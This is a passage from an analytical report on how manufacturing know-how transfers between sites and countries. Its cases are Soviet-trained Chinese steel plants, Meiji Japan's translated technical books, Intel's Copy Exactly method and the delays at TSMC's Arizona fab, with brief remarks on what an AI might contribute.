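The long-run gap seems to come from improvements the trained plants made later. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China had very little contact with foreign industry, only the plants with training made more high-quality steel, developed new processes and replaced their obsolete Soviet machines with better ones. In those respects, the plants that received only machinery did no better than plants that received nothing. Training also spread to the trained plants' suppliers and customers, which became more productive,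 while those of the other plants did not.

This is the best evidence in the section that people matter, since the 91 plants without training had the hardware and the blueprints. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because much of what the Soviet experts taught was codified. They gave engineers classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and lectured on planning. They taught supervisors statistical quality control and had each outgoing shift inspect the machines before handing them over. The data do not show how much of the 48.7% came from such lessons and how much from watching an experienced person run a furnace. A purely cognitive AI would already know the mathematics and the quality control, and could presumably teach them.

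The furnaces were so new that most of the Soviet experts had little experience with them and had to learn to operate them before leaving for China. They must have had a general understanding of steelmaking that let them master an unfamiliar machine quickly and then explain it to others.

No group of plants in the study received training without machinery, so Giorcelli and Li cannot estimate the effect of training alone. Managers also had reasons to misreport, because the plants were state-owned and worked to government targets. Giorcelli and Li reply that the reports were for internal use, that other firms in the industry checked them, and that customers could check tonnages. They also found the same pattern in separate records of the technology each plant adopted.

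### Translated manuals in Meiji Japan

Japan's industrialization in the late nineteenth century is the strongest evidence that codified knowledge helped countries copy foreign industries. Japan opened to foreign trade in 1858 and began sweeping reforms in 1868, but manufactured goods were still about a quarter of its exports in 1883. Their share then rose suddenly and stayed at around 60% from the late 1890s. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) links this change to the number of technical books available in Japanese.

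A search of library catalogues in 33 languages found that English, French, German and Italian accounted for 84% of all technical books in 1870. Only 71 were in Arabic. Japanese had no words for things like the telegraph, so each translator might invent a different one. The Japanese government produced dictionaries in 1862 and 1871 that standardized technical terms, and it employed most of the translators. Japan had translated 8 Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, and by 1900 the total was 608. By 1890 there were more technical books in Japanese than in any language except English and French.

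A rise in books followed by a rise in exports could be a coincidence, so Juhász and colleagues looked at which industries grew. They reasoned that technical literature should help most in industries where British inventors had produced the most useful new knowledge. To measure this, they compared the vocabulary of each industry's English manuals with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. If a and b list how heavily each word k features in the two sets of texts, the similarity between them is

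cos(a, b) = Σ aₖbₖ / (√Σ aₖ² × √Σ bₖ²)

The score is 1 when the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no words in common. It is high for textiles and low for charcoal.

In Japan, exports from an industry one standard deviation higher on this measure grew 12 percentage points a year faster between 1880 and 1910, and its productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster. The pattern appeared only from about 1890, once the books existed. In data covering 37 countries and colonies, Juhász and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect in places that spoke one of the four well-supplied European languages, and on average none elsewhere. They conclude that access to technical knowledge, which at the time usually meant having it in one's own language, was necessary but not sufficient for industrialization.

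Japan's hiring of foreigners had peaked by 1875, but the export share did not change for another eight years, which suggests that foreign experts alone were not enough. The delay may also simply be the time their pupils needed to set up firms. In the Chinese steel plants, the benefit of training appeared within two years, but those plants were already running, whereas Japan had to create its modern industries first.

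The result isolates the effect of books less cleanly than the timing suggests. Industries that relied heavily on British inventions would also have gained most from imported machines and from workers experienced in running them. If the supply of these machines and workers also grew during the 1880s, the same industries would have pulled ahead. The similarity measure uses English texts, so it also cannot be used to test whether a Japanese industry with more translated manuals did better than one with fewer. Juhász and colleagues say that codified knowledge needs matching investment in tacit knowledge, such as a master spinner's hand movements. They report that the Japanese government paid for both.

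Ishikawa Masatatsu, who set up Japan's first cotton-spinning mill, could read Dutch but not English, so he had to have an English book on the subject translated into Dutch. Juhász and colleagues use the episode to show how a language barrier slows a copier. The barrier clearly did slow him, but the translation took only one of the eleven years between his appointment as technical adviser and the mill's opening in 1867.

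An AI trained on the world's technical literature would not face Japan's translation problem, though the people it directed still might. Japan also spent heavily on schools, since a manual is useful only to people who can follow it. Several large cotton mills ran their own training schools, with textbooks taken mainly from the catalogues and instructions of Platt Brothers, a British machine-maker. Those mills evidently thought beginners could learn a good deal of spinning from written material if someone taught it to them beside the machines. By 1910, Japanese textile mills got 96 to 98% as much output per unit of capital as British mills, while Chinese mills got 66 to 79%.

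### Hiring people who have done it before

A country or laboratory that lacks experience with a technology can try to hire someone who has it. Before the Second World War, laboratories that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often failed to build one without a student of its inventor, E. O. Lawrence of Berkeley, even though his group had published many papers on it. Merle Tuve, a leading experimental physicist in Washington, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work. Dennis, who recounts this, also reports that Iran seems to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach one specialized skill.

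The number of foreign experts need not be large. According to Soviet records, 5,092 Soviet technical personnel were in China between 1952 and 1959, while the 156 Projects employed about 5.5 million people, or roughly one expert for every 1,100 workers. Giorcelli and Li warn that no reliable total exists, and many plants never had an expert. Even so, a few thousand experts teaching for a few years were enough to produce differences that were still growing four decades later.

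China could not easily move its experts to where they would be most useful. Each team had learned particular machines, and its translators had learned the vocabulary of a particular project. The translators' specialization would matter less today because software can translate. The experts' narrow training would still be a problem, which suggests that a planner with money may have to hire separately for each process.

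Governments also obstruct the transfer of skills. After 1945 some Japanese engineers stayed in Manchuria, where Japan had built steelworks during its occupation, and China employed them to train young staff. They could do little to make up for the equipment the Soviet army had taken, which had cut steelmaking capacity by at least half. When Soviet aid arrived, China barred the Japanese from operating the new machines for fear that they would spy, and most had gone home by 1953. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reports that there was no exodus of unemployed Soviet weapons scientists after the Cold War, though many people had expected them to sell their services to other states.

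### Money, materials, suppliers and politics

The Soviet government ordered both copying projects at about the same time and treated both as urgent. Copying the bomber from hardware took two years, and copying the bomb from documents took four. The existing industrial base probably explains more of this difference than the form of the information. The Soviet Union already had factories that made large aircraft, but it had no industry that produced fissile material, and it would have had to build one even with a perfect description of the American bomb.

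How fast China could copy Soviet industry depended largely on capital and the supply of machines. The 156 Projects cost the equivalent of about 46% of China's annual output in 1949. Soviet factories had to make the machines specially and often lacked the capacity, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of what they made. Chinese engineers could not have shortened these delays by knowing more about furnaces. The delays, together with a shortage of experts and translators, left 206 of the 304 steel plants without the full transfer.

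Political decisions cut off know-how as well as goods. The United States ended its atomic cooperation with Britain by law in 1946. The Soviet experts who left China in 1960 took all the relevant documents with them, and China remained under a Western embargo until at least 1978. If an industry stagnated after its foreign advisers left, missing documents may have been part of the cause, so blaming only the loss of tacit knowledge could be a mistake.

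On this evidence, a lack of know-how seldom stopped a determined government from copying an industry. It affected how many attempts failed, how good the product was, and above all whether the copier could improve on what it had been given. How long copying took depended more on whether the country already had related industries and could get the equipment. An AI that planned well might reduce some of the delays, but it would not have prevented a railway accident in the Soviet Union or ended the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing.

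### Which cases people remember

Historians write about spectacular failures and surprising successes. A firm that buys a standard machine, reads the manual and is soon making good product leaves little to study. Cases collected from the literature therefore tend to make copying look either harder or more heroic than it usually is. Nuclear weapons programmes are a particularly unrepresentative sample. Only nine countries have the weapons, every programme is secretive, and most countries that could have tried chose not to, so their absence is not evidence that they lacked the skill.

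The evidence from Japan has a similar problem. Juhász and colleagues chose Japan because its growth was exceptional. Their comparison with 36 other places helps, but Japan is still the only poor country in the data that suddenly acquired a technical literature, so it is hard to rule out that something else about Japan in the 1880s favoured the same industries.

The Chinese steel study is less exposed to selection bias because it includes every plant in the programme and all 304 were still operating in 2000. Seven years after delivery, the average plant that had received machinery but no training was making 12% more steel than the plants that had received nothing. Clark's account of Tangshan, with its new Soviet furnace and heaps of scrap, could therefore mislead a reader who took it as proof that machines are useless without know-how.

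## Why did Intel copy its factories down to the pipework?

Yields fell when the American chip-maker Intel copied its own processes into its own factories in the 1980s. Its task should have been much easier than that of Soviet and Chinese engineers, who had to copy foreign industries with whatever machines, documents and teachers they could get. Intel's receiving engineers could telephone the people who had developed the process, and no embargo or rival obstructed the transfer.

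### The Intel U

Intel (1998) reported in its technology journal that performance predictably dropped and later recovered whenever the company moved a new technology or product from development to manufacturing. Staff called this the Intel U, after the shape it made on a graph of yield against time. They also used the word "refsnart", "transfer" spelled backwards, according to TechInsights' *Craig Barrett*, a summary of an interview with the executive who took over Intel's factories in 1985.

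Gerhard Parker, who ran process development at Intel from 1977 and later manufacturing as well, describes the problem that led Intel to copy its factories in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Gerhard “Gerry” Parker* (2016). His group wrote out the process steps and made sure they more or less worked. Manufacturing engineers then adjusted them, and the factory usually adjusted them again. Reaching good yields took about 100,000 wafers. When Intel gave the process to a second factory, it started again at the bottom of the learning curve and needed another 100,000.

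The engineers had sensible reasons for these changes. A transferred process had to go through lengthy quality tests anyway, so the transfer was a convenient time to buy the latest machines or improve a recipe. A factory that already made other chips would alter the new process to suit its existing equipment. In Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), Barrett recalled that six plants were nominally running the same technology with different machines and recipes, and that it was almost impossible to move a product from one to another.

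Intel had once avoided part of the problem. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) explains that the founders made development engineers create new processes on the production lines, using the same machines as the factory staff. This worked well in the 1970s, but by 1983 demand for chips had grown so much that the two groups were competing for the machines. The developers could not get enough time on them and handed over processes that were not ready.

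### Why small differences matter

Small failure rates compound more as a process gets longer. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the yield is about 61% for 500 steps and 37% for 1,000. Raising each step's success rate to 99.99% brings the 1,000-step yield to about 90%. An engineer who tested one step 1,000 times at the worse rate would expect one failure, but would see none 37% of the time. A small trial can therefore miss a difference that cuts the factory's yield from about 90% to 37%.

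In a real fab, one fault may spoil a whole wafer or only a few of the chips on it. Engineers therefore record line yield, the share of wafers that reach the end of the line, separately from die yield, the share of chips on a finished wafer that work. More chips fail when workers package and test them. Intel gives round figures for all three:

| | 1975 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Line yield | 40% | 90% |
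| Die yield | 40% | 85% |
| Assembly and test yield | 90% | 99% |
| All three multiplied | 14% | 76% |

The 14% agrees with Lécuyer, who puts Intel's yields in the 1970s at 10 to 20%.

Chips also grew over this period, from 30 to 150 square millimetres in the same set of figures. If defects land on a wafer at random, a chip five times as large has five times as many on average. At the defect rate that gave a die yield of 40% in 1975, the larger chip would have had a die yield of 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Parker remembers that Intel's first 386 processors, which were large for their time, yielded one working chip for every two wafers.

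As chip features shrank, conditions that engineers had safely ignored began to affect the result. Intel gives barometric pressure and the temperature of the very pure rinse water as examples. In one case, the length of a hose that cooled an electrode had a catastrophic effect. As with the lead in the TEA laser, nobody had thought of the hose's length as a setting.

Experienced engineers could also suspect the wrong cause. When some of Intel's chips made occasional errors, Parker bought roughly 10,000 pounds of lead and built a cave of it around a test system to find out whether cosmic rays were responsible. The errors continued, because the radiation was coming from the chips' own ceramic packages.

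### How Copy Exactly works

Intel's remedy was a method called Copy Exactly. Engineers copy everything that might affect the process, or how people run it, down to the finest detail. They may depart from the original only if a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit or an exact copy is physically impossible. Factories in Europe, for example, may have to use a different mains voltage. Engineers cannot leave something out merely because they see no reason it should matter.

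Intel wrote a list of questions and answers to settle arguments about copying. One engineer asked whether he could use a pump with fewer bends in its vacuum line if the pressure was the same. The answer was no. The two arrangements might give the same result under ideal conditions, but only an identical one could guarantee it as the pressure changed, the surroundings varied and the equipment aged.

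The new line has to match the original at four levels:

1. Physical inputs, meaning the materials and energy that reach each process chamber, such as gas flows, temperatures and pressures. Engineers also match the equipment that supplies them, including pipe diameters, the number of bends, circuit boards and software.
2. The output of each step, such as the thickness, electrical resistance and composition of a film.
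3. Modules, which are groups of steps. Engineers check these by building simple test structures, such as capacitors and long winding metal lines.
4. The finished product.

Engineers run statistical tests at each level and move to the next only when the two lines match. If they do not match, the engineers have to find the cause, which often means going back to the previous level.

Engineers must never compensate for a mismatch by adjusting something else. For example, a film might come out too thin because the gas flow at the new site is slightly low. Running the step for longer would restore the thickness, but it might also change the film's internal stress, which perhaps nobody measures. The chips could then pass their tests but fail in use, and anyone investigating would have to find two differences, the gas flow and the run time, instead of one.

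Further rules keep the sites alike. Engineers at any site may propose an improvement, but all sites adopt it together, within a week or on an agreed schedule. Suppliers must introduce their improvements on the development line first. All sites use the same documents, so nobody works from an old version. When the first machine of each kind arrives at a new site, engineers audit it and fill in a form listing each difference from the original, its risk and the plan for correcting it. Teams from both lines keep auditing both lines after production starts.

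Parker had been moving Intel in this direction for years. When two of his groups were using different brands of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that transfers a pattern to the wafer, he put them in a room and said he would toss a coin if they hadn't chosen one within two hours. Either brand would evidently do, but Parker wanted all the groups to use the same one so that they could pool their experience and shift production between factories.

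Factory managers and engineers disliked Copy Exactly because Intel now judged them on how well they replicated a process instead of how much they improved it, and some engineers resigned. When one of the 21 managers at a meeting asked Barrett whether they could vote on the plan, he said they could, but that he had 22 votes.

### Before and after

Intel names each process generation after its smallest feature size, in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). In the 1-micron generation, with the old approach, the first factory roughly matched the development line at first, but their yields drifted apart near the end of the second year. Staff on the development line were working on yield, while staff at the factory were working on volume. Two more factories needed several months of special effort to catch up. In the 0.8-micron generation, a reliability problem delayed a new factory and a new product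 by three months, and yields took about a year to become equal.

Intel reports that it developed Copy Exactly for the next generation, at 0.5 micron, and that two new factories then had the same yields as the development line. All three lines later improved together. By the 0.25-micron generation, new factories routinely matched the original from the first test wafer.

The 0.5-micron transfer had one subtle fault, which damaged the chips' thin metal lines. Because almost everything else was identical, engineers only had to review the exceptions they had allowed and look for copying mistakes. This left two possible causes, and within a week a simple experiment showed that somebody had made a typing error when entering a recipe. Intel estimated that finding the error would have taken many weeks under the old approach.

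The cause of a fault is much easier to find when two factories differ in only a few ways. If they differ in k ways, and any combination of the differences could be causing the fault, there are 2ᵏ combinations to consider. Two differences give four combinations, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Well-designed experiments need far fewer trials, but the work still grows with every difference.

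### What else changed at Intel

That comparison comes entirely from Intel, which was proud of the method and was comparing different generations of technology. Lécuyer, a historian with no stake in the method, largely agrees. He finds that factories took two years to reach the development line's yield before Intel adopted the method, and did so almost at once afterwards. However, his agreement is weaker confirmation because he relies partly on Intel's published account and on interviews with its executives.

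Sources differ on when Intel began using Copy Exactly. Lécuyer says Intel copied its Oregon development line, including the length of every water-pipe connection, when it transferred the process for the 486 processor in the late 1980s. Intel's account gives a later date for Copy Exactly, and the earliest internal document it lists on the method is from February 1992. The practice probably became stricter in stages. Lécuyer also reports that Intel's yields rose from roughly 50% in 1985 to more than 80% in 1992. If Intel's dates are right, most of that improvement came before the full method was in use.

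Several other changes could explain the improvement. Intel closed its least productive factories, automated the rest and paid equipment suppliers bonuses for keeping machines running. Its machines went from being in use 20% of the time to 60%. Intel also converted a redundant memory-chip factory in Oregon into the development line that other sites would copy. Engineers there now had to keep working on a process until it gave high yields in something close to real production, so the other sites had a much better process to copy.

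Intel learned much of this from Japan. From 1983, its engineers visited plants belonging to the Japanese chip-makers Oki and Sanyo and found yields of around 90%. The manager of Intel's Tokyo office had been reporting Japan's lead for some time. "Nobody believed him, including me," Intel's head of production said later. In 1985 and 1986, engineers and managers spent long periods at both firms studying their equipment and procedures.

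Barrett made about 20 trips himself. After two years he and his colleagues concluded that the Japanese were applying good engineering and statistics with discipline, and doing nothing very sophisticated or secret. Intel could have found most of that in textbooks. Parker thought the trips mattered more for waking up the factory managers than for finding things to copy. Intel's managers seem to have needed to see the standard of work before they would hold themselves to it, much as the Glasgow physicists learned patience from their Russian visitor.

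Copy Exactly does resemble one Japanese habit. Intel's engineers used to try to remove the source of a kind of defect only after proving that the defect reduced yield, whereas Japanese engineers cleaned up their chemicals, gas lines and buildings without waiting for proof. Copy Exactly likewise removes differences between factories before anyone has shown that they do harm.

The Japanese firms, Intel's strongest competitors, used different processes at each plant, though, and expanded production quickly by raising yields fast at each one. Exact copying was therefore only one way to get a new fab working quickly.

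### The price of changing nothing

Shang-Yi Chiang, who led research and development at the Taiwanese chip-maker TSMC, argues against the method in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022). He grants that copying exactly carries much less risk. But when more efficient equipment came on the market a year later, he says, TSMC would adopt it and Intel would not, so TSMC's costs fell below Intel's. He adds that Intel could sell a wafer of its processors for $20,000, while TSMC got only $4,000 and had to save money wherever it could.

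These prices help explain why both companies may have been right. Suppose a new machine would save $100 per wafer over the next year but carries a 5% chance of losing three months' output. The expected loss is 1.25% of the year's sales, which is $250 per wafer for Intel and $50 for TSMC. On average, TSMC would gain from installing the machine and Intel would lose.

Chiang was judging a competitor from outside. A commenter on Nenni's *How TSMC Beat Intel*, a post on a chip-industry forum, claims to have worked for an Intel supplier and gives an example. In 2015, he writes, the supplier was still installing version 10 of a controller's software at most Intel sites, although version 21 was available. By then, upgrading would have meant changing a great many controllers at every site that made the same product. The comment is anonymous and therefore weak evidence, but such cases would be expected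 under the rules.

TSMC's flexibility sometimes caused problems. In its 0.18-micron process, it switched to a new insulating material that workers could apply as a liquid and spin flat, which was cheaper than depositing an insulator from a gas. The material passed every reliability test in development but failed in volume production. TSMC's engineers worked through Christmas and both the Western and Chinese New Years to switch back to the old material. Texas Instruments had the same problem with the new material.

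Chiang thought the new material shrank differently as it dried, but said he could not explain the failure beyond that. Even so, the failure led him to refuse any spun-on insulator at 0.13 micron. IBM chose one and ran into reliability problems, and TSMC shipped first.

Intel warns against using Copy Exactly during development, because creating a new process requires people to change things. Volume production also needs constant improvement, so Intel says factories should stay matched without being identical at every moment, and one site should test a new approach before the others adopt it. Intel also advises against spending money to match things that have no effect on the process. This is hard to do when nobody is sure what those things are, and Barrett told his Stanford audience that Intel's factories even had the same paint and tiles.

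### Copying without understanding

Intel's engineers had developed the process themselves and could measure anything they liked, but they could not say which details mattered. If they had been able to, Intel would have copied only those details. This is good evidence that production depends on more than what is written in the recipe, even when the people who wrote it are highly skilled and want to share it.

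The same method shows that a company can transfer a process without first identifying what the recipe omits. An engineer who fits a hose of the same length does not need to know why the length matters. Some manufacturing knowledge is built into a factory's equipment and layout, and people can reproduce it by measuring. A purely cognitive AI could do much of this work, because it would not need a feel for the machines to compare readings from two lines, track every difference and refuse requests for local adjustments.

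Intel also trained workers for new factories in existing ones. Before it opened its factory in Ireland, 300 Irish employees worked alongside the staff of a Californian fab, then went home with exactly the same recipe and equipment. Intel lists training methods among the things it copied, and the quality of maintenance work among the things that affect yield. Its results therefore do not show how well a factory would do with a perfect copy of the hardware and a workforce that had never seen it run. TSMC also moved people. Chiang recalls that when its American subsidiary WaferTech was performing badly in 1999, TSMC sent over a team of 20, including a fab manager, for two years, and they fixed it.

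The method also needs a working original that the copier can inspect in detail, which a competitor or foreign government is unlikely to allow. Copying without understanding also requires the same equipment, parts and materials. Parker sometimes made suppliers keep building a machine that they wanted to replace with a newer model, but a smaller customer might not have been able to insist. Tupolev's engineers could not get American aluminium, so they needed judgement as well as measurements.

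A new industry has no working factory to copy, and neither does a new generation of an old industry. Intel had to develop each new process by experiment before any other site could copy it. It still works in two stages. According to All About Industries' *Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona Starts 18A Mass Production*, the company piloted its recent 18A process in Oregon before moving the production ramp to Arizona. An AI building many identical factories could avoid repeating the development work at each one, but someone would first have to get one running.

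## What delayed TSMC's factory in Arizona?

When TSMC agreed in May 2020 to build a fab in Phoenix, Arizona, it already had working fabs to copy, money for the project and experienced engineers it could send. Even so, it announced in July 2023 that production would slip from 2024 to 2025. Most of the delay arose while crews were still installing the machines, before the fab had processed any wafers, so it may not show that TSMC's know-how was hard to transfer.

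### How late was it?

Shilov (2023) gives the dates from the start of construction to the announcement in *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*. Bloomberg (2024) gives the date of the trial wafers, and TSMC's annual report for 2024 gives the start of volume production.

| Date | First Arizona fab |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Construction starts |
| Mid-2022 | Builders finish the building, slightly late |
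| December 2022 | First production machines arrive |
| July 2023 | TSMC postpones production to 2025 |
| April 2024 | First trial wafers |
| October to December 2024 | Volume production starts |

Shilov puts the original target at early 2024, while Gordon (2023), in *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers*, puts it at late 2024, so the fab started anywhere from on time to about nine months late. TSMC's annual report describes the start as earlier than scheduled, which is true only of the revised schedule TSMC set in 2023.

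Shilov's date seems more likely, because equipping a fab normally takes about a year and the first machines arrived in Phoenix in December 2022. The first trial wafers came 16 months later, and volume production followed only six to eight months after that.

### Installing the machines

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said there were too few workers with "the specialized expertise required for equipment installation in a semiconductor-grade facility". Installers have to connect the machines to supplies of gas, chemicals and water, and the pipework and the position of the equipment can affect the quality of the chips, according to Nikkei Asia's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona*. Few Americans had recent practice at this work. Before TSMC's plant, the last major American chip plant had opened in 2013, according to Goodman's *18,000 reasons it's so hard to build a chip factory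 in America*.

Some of this expertise is surely tacit, but it is knowledge of how to fit out a fab, not how to run the process inside it. Much of it also seems to have been ordinary skill that workers could learn fairly quickly. Liu expected experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers "for a short period of time". United Integrated Services (UIS), a Taiwanese builder of chip plants that worked on the site, now has 380 employees in Arizona and hired nearly all of them locally.

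Getting the crews to work in the right order was a separate problem. A project manager at UIS remembered a time when "everyone was yelling at each other" to get their own part of the work done first. The company also ran short of components and had to set up its own warehouses. A purely cognitive AI might have helped here, since scheduling crews and ordering parts are planning problems.

TSMC may also have had less reason to hurry than it admitted. Gordon points out that chip demand was weak in 2023 and that TSMC expected its sales to fall by 10% that year. The company has since changed its schedule to suit demand, bringing its second Arizona fab forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Still, the shortage of installers was probably real, because TSMC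 would hardly have sent hundreds of technicians across the Pacific if it had been happy to wait.

### Unions, visas and permits

The construction unions disputed TSMC's explanation. Rest of World reports that they complained of safety hazards and suspected TSMC of using the shortage as an excuse to bring in cheap labour. They also urged the immigration authorities to block the technicians' visas, according to Goodman. In December 2023 TSMC and the unions agreed on a training programme, openness about site safety and a focus on local hiring.

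The visa dispute was about jobs and safety, so it was a separate problem from the shortage of skill and tacit knowledge. It could have made that shortage worse by keeping out the people who knew how to install the machines, but TSMC eventually brought in more than 500 experienced workers from Taiwan. It is unclear how much the dispute delayed the factory.

Permits were another obstacle unrelated to making chips. In Taiwan, TSMC builds in dedicated industrial zones where a project generally needs one permit from a central authority. Goodman reports that in Arizona it needed thousands of approvals from city, county, state and federal bodies. Intel had run fabs in the area since 1980, but in a different city, and Phoenix had no rules for such a plant. TSMC spent $35 million on experts who worked with local officials to write about 18,000 rules.

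Officials and builders had to learn the procedures together. UIS expected the inspection of one small area's electricity supply to take a day, but it took three months. Once the rules were written down, other builders could use them. An AI could probably have drafted them faster, but the officials would still have had to agree to them and inspect the work.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the Arizona fab had taken at least twice as long to build as one in Taiwan, and he blamed permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bureaucracy and distance mean TSMC's U.S. fabs may always be behind Taiwan*. But he had an interest in easier permits, and the building itself was finished only slightly late, although its schedule may already have allowed for American bureaucracy. Permits probably caused more delay during installation, when inspectors were dealing with unfamiliar equipment.

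TSMC sometimes had the local knowledge it needed and ignored it. David Amiri, a former Phoenix fire inspector who joined the company in 2022, told Goodman he had warned that the sprinkler system was too small for the local safety code. His manager wanted the Taiwanese design unchanged. An inspector for TSMC's insurer later demanded a larger system, and the alteration cost at least $100,000. This is one former employee's account, but it illustrates a mistake that more process knowledge would not have prevented, since the requirement was in writing and somebody on the staff knew it. Even Intel's Copy Exactly rules allowed exceptions for local conditions such as mains voltage.

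### Suppliers and costs

Chip plants need exceptionally pure chemicals, and few firms in Arizona made them. Lee reports Wei's estimate that chemicals cost five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. TSMC found it worthwhile to ship sulphuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and truck it to Phoenix. A new chemical plant can need up to 12 months of extra testing before a fab will accept its product. Several suppliers, including LCY Chemical and Solvay, put their American projects on hold because of high costs and labour shortages.

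The chemical makers presumably have tacit knowledge of their own, but TSMC could buy their chemicals without moving that knowledge to Arizona. The gaps in local supply therefore probably raised the factory's costs more than they delayed it.

According to TSMC (2025), the Arizona fab was the main reason its gross margin (the share of sales left after production costs) fell by slightly more than one percentage point in the second quarter of 2025. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company forecast that its growing overseas fabs would reduce gross margin by two to three points over the next few years, and later by three to four. These high costs look more like a result of the difficulties in Arizona than a cause of the delay. They might make a company reluctant to build abroad, but TSMC had subsidies and important customers to satisfy.

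### What the Americans learned in Taiwan

In 2021, while the Phoenix factory was under construction, TSMC flew about 600 newly hired Americans to Tainan, Taiwan, to train at Fab 18, its most advanced volume plant. Most stayed for one to two years. Rest of World spoke to more than 20 current and former employees of the Arizona plant, both American and Taiwanese, and many of the Americans were disappointed with what they had been taught.

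Some of the American trainees said they had mostly watched and had rarely handled a problem themselves. One engineer, whom Rest of World calls Bruce, compared it to watching a maths teacher work through hundreds of problems and then failing the test for lack of practice. Like Collins's physicists visiting a working laboratory, the trainees were close to people who had the know-how. But the physicists then went home and built the apparatus, while many of the Americans had nothing to practise on.

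The language barrier made this worse. Meetings and documents were mostly in Mandarin, and one manager told a trainee to follow the daily handover meeting by looking at the slides. Each American was supposed to have a Taiwanese partner, but some partners were too busy and others had just come from a different production line. TSMC barred staff from uploading its documents to Google, so one engineer copied the Chinese characters into a handwriting-recognition program. An AI translator that TSMC trusted with its secrets would have removed much of this difficulty, but it would not have given the trainees faults to fix.

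Back in Phoenix, American engineers again complained that managers gave the important tasks to Taiwanese staff. One joked that the main skill he had learned at TSMC was making PowerPoint slides. Taiwanese engineers told Rest of World that the Americans were arrogant and that it was hard to get them to do things.

These interviews are useful but limited. All the employees were anonymous, TSMC did not answer Rest of World's questions, and people with grievances are more likely to talk to a reporter. The interviews also took place before volume production began, so they cannot show how well the Americans eventually did the work. A lawsuit by 28 current and former employees provides some support. It alleges that managers sidelined Americans by doing business in Chinese, but it is also only one side's account.

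### What the Taiwanese engineers did in Phoenix

Shilov reports that the roughly 500 visiting technicians knew how to install production machines, make them work together and build a fab's mechanical and electrical systems. About 12,000 people were working on the site each day at the time, or about one visiting technician for every 24 workers. The Soviet Union had sent roughly one expert for every 1,100 workers on its Chinese projects.

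Starting in late 2022, hundreds of TSMC's Taiwanese employees also moved to Phoenix, many with their families. They helped install machines, dealt with suppliers and prepared for production. By early 2024, about half of the plant's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. TSMC had therefore moved many experienced workers to Arizona along with its manufacturing process.

For a time many of these people had no fab to run. Engineers meant to operate the production lines worked remotely for Fab 18 or supervised construction crews, and some picked up rubbish on the site. This is the best evidence in the interviews that a lack of process know-how did not delay the fab, because engineers who had it were in Phoenix waiting for the machines.

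It also makes it unlikely that the clash of work cultures caused much of the delay. Twelve-hour days and public scolding drove Americans away, and at least dozens left before finishing training. A former manager said the company's poor reputation on the review site Glassdoor made it harder to hire experienced people. These problems could have hurt the fab badly once it was running, but installation was late for other reasons.

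TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, thinks the company is good partly because of its work habits. He has said that a machine that breaks down at one in the morning gets repaired at two in Taiwan, but not until the next morning in the United States. If he is right, some of TSMC's advantage comes from what its employees expect of each other, which resembles Collins's collective tacit knowledge. But it might equally come from paying well by Taiwanese standards, and a manager elsewhere could get repairs done as quickly with a properly staffed night shift.

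### The same company in Japan

TSMC started building a fab in Kumamoto, Japan, about a year after it started in Arizona. The Kumamoto fab opened in February 2024, and both fabs began volume production in the last quarter of that year, so the Japanese one took about a year less. TSMC supplied the know-how for both, so the difference must come from the locations or the fabs themselves. Rest of World credits the Japanese government's support, local partners and construction crews that worked around the clock.

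However, the Kumamoto fab makes less advanced chips and may have been easier to equip. The comparison suggests that location mattered, but it cannot show how much of the year's delay was due to location.

TSMC has not always built quickly in Japan either. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Wei blamed traffic jams for delays to the company's expansion in Kumamoto, while the American project moved ahead quickly. The second Kumamoto fab should start production in 2028, according to UDN's Chinese-language report on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. ANI's *TSMC plans 3nm semiconductor manufacturing at second Japan factory* adds that TSMC will invest in stages as demand develops, if the government continues its support.

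### Other projects in Arizona

By late 2026 TSMC was fitting out a second fab in Phoenix, which can be compared with the first because the company and location are the same. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the first machines would arrive in the last quarter of the year. By October TSMC had finished the building and was planning volume production for the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

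If TSMC keeps to this schedule, it will take nine to twelve months to get from the first machines to volume production, compared with 22 to 24 months at the first fab. One would expect that speedup if local crews and inspectors had learned how to do the work. But the schedule is still a plan, and TSMC had planned on about a year for the first fab too. The company also has much stronger demand to meet this time.

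The third fab is on a slower schedule than the first. TSMC broke ground in April 2025, according to UDN's *台積電衝先進製程…台美大進擊 法人看好「技術領先、贏者全拿」優勢*, and Chen reports that its machines are due in September 2027. The gap between groundbreaking and machines is therefore 29 months, compared with 20 for the first fab. The third fab will make more advanced chips, which may explain some of the difference, but Wei still names labour shortages and air-pollution rules among the limits on building in Arizona.

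TSMC has kept expanding in Arizona despite the delays. By July 2026, it had begun preparing the site for a fourth fab. The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026) reported in November that the company would break ground on a fifth phase on 4 December and had now pledged $265 billion for American chipmaking.

An American company, Amkor, also had trouble building near Phoenix. It packages finished chips, fitting them together for use in electronic devices, and in late 2023 it announced a $2 billion plant in the neighbouring city of Peoria. The planned building then doubled in height and more than quadrupled in floor area. Residents packed council meetings and threatened to sue, and the city had to find a larger and more remote site before Amkor could break ground. The case shows that an American firm could lose time in the same area before manufacturing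 know-how mattered, though it is not evidence about installing chipmaking machines, because a packaging plant is not a fab.

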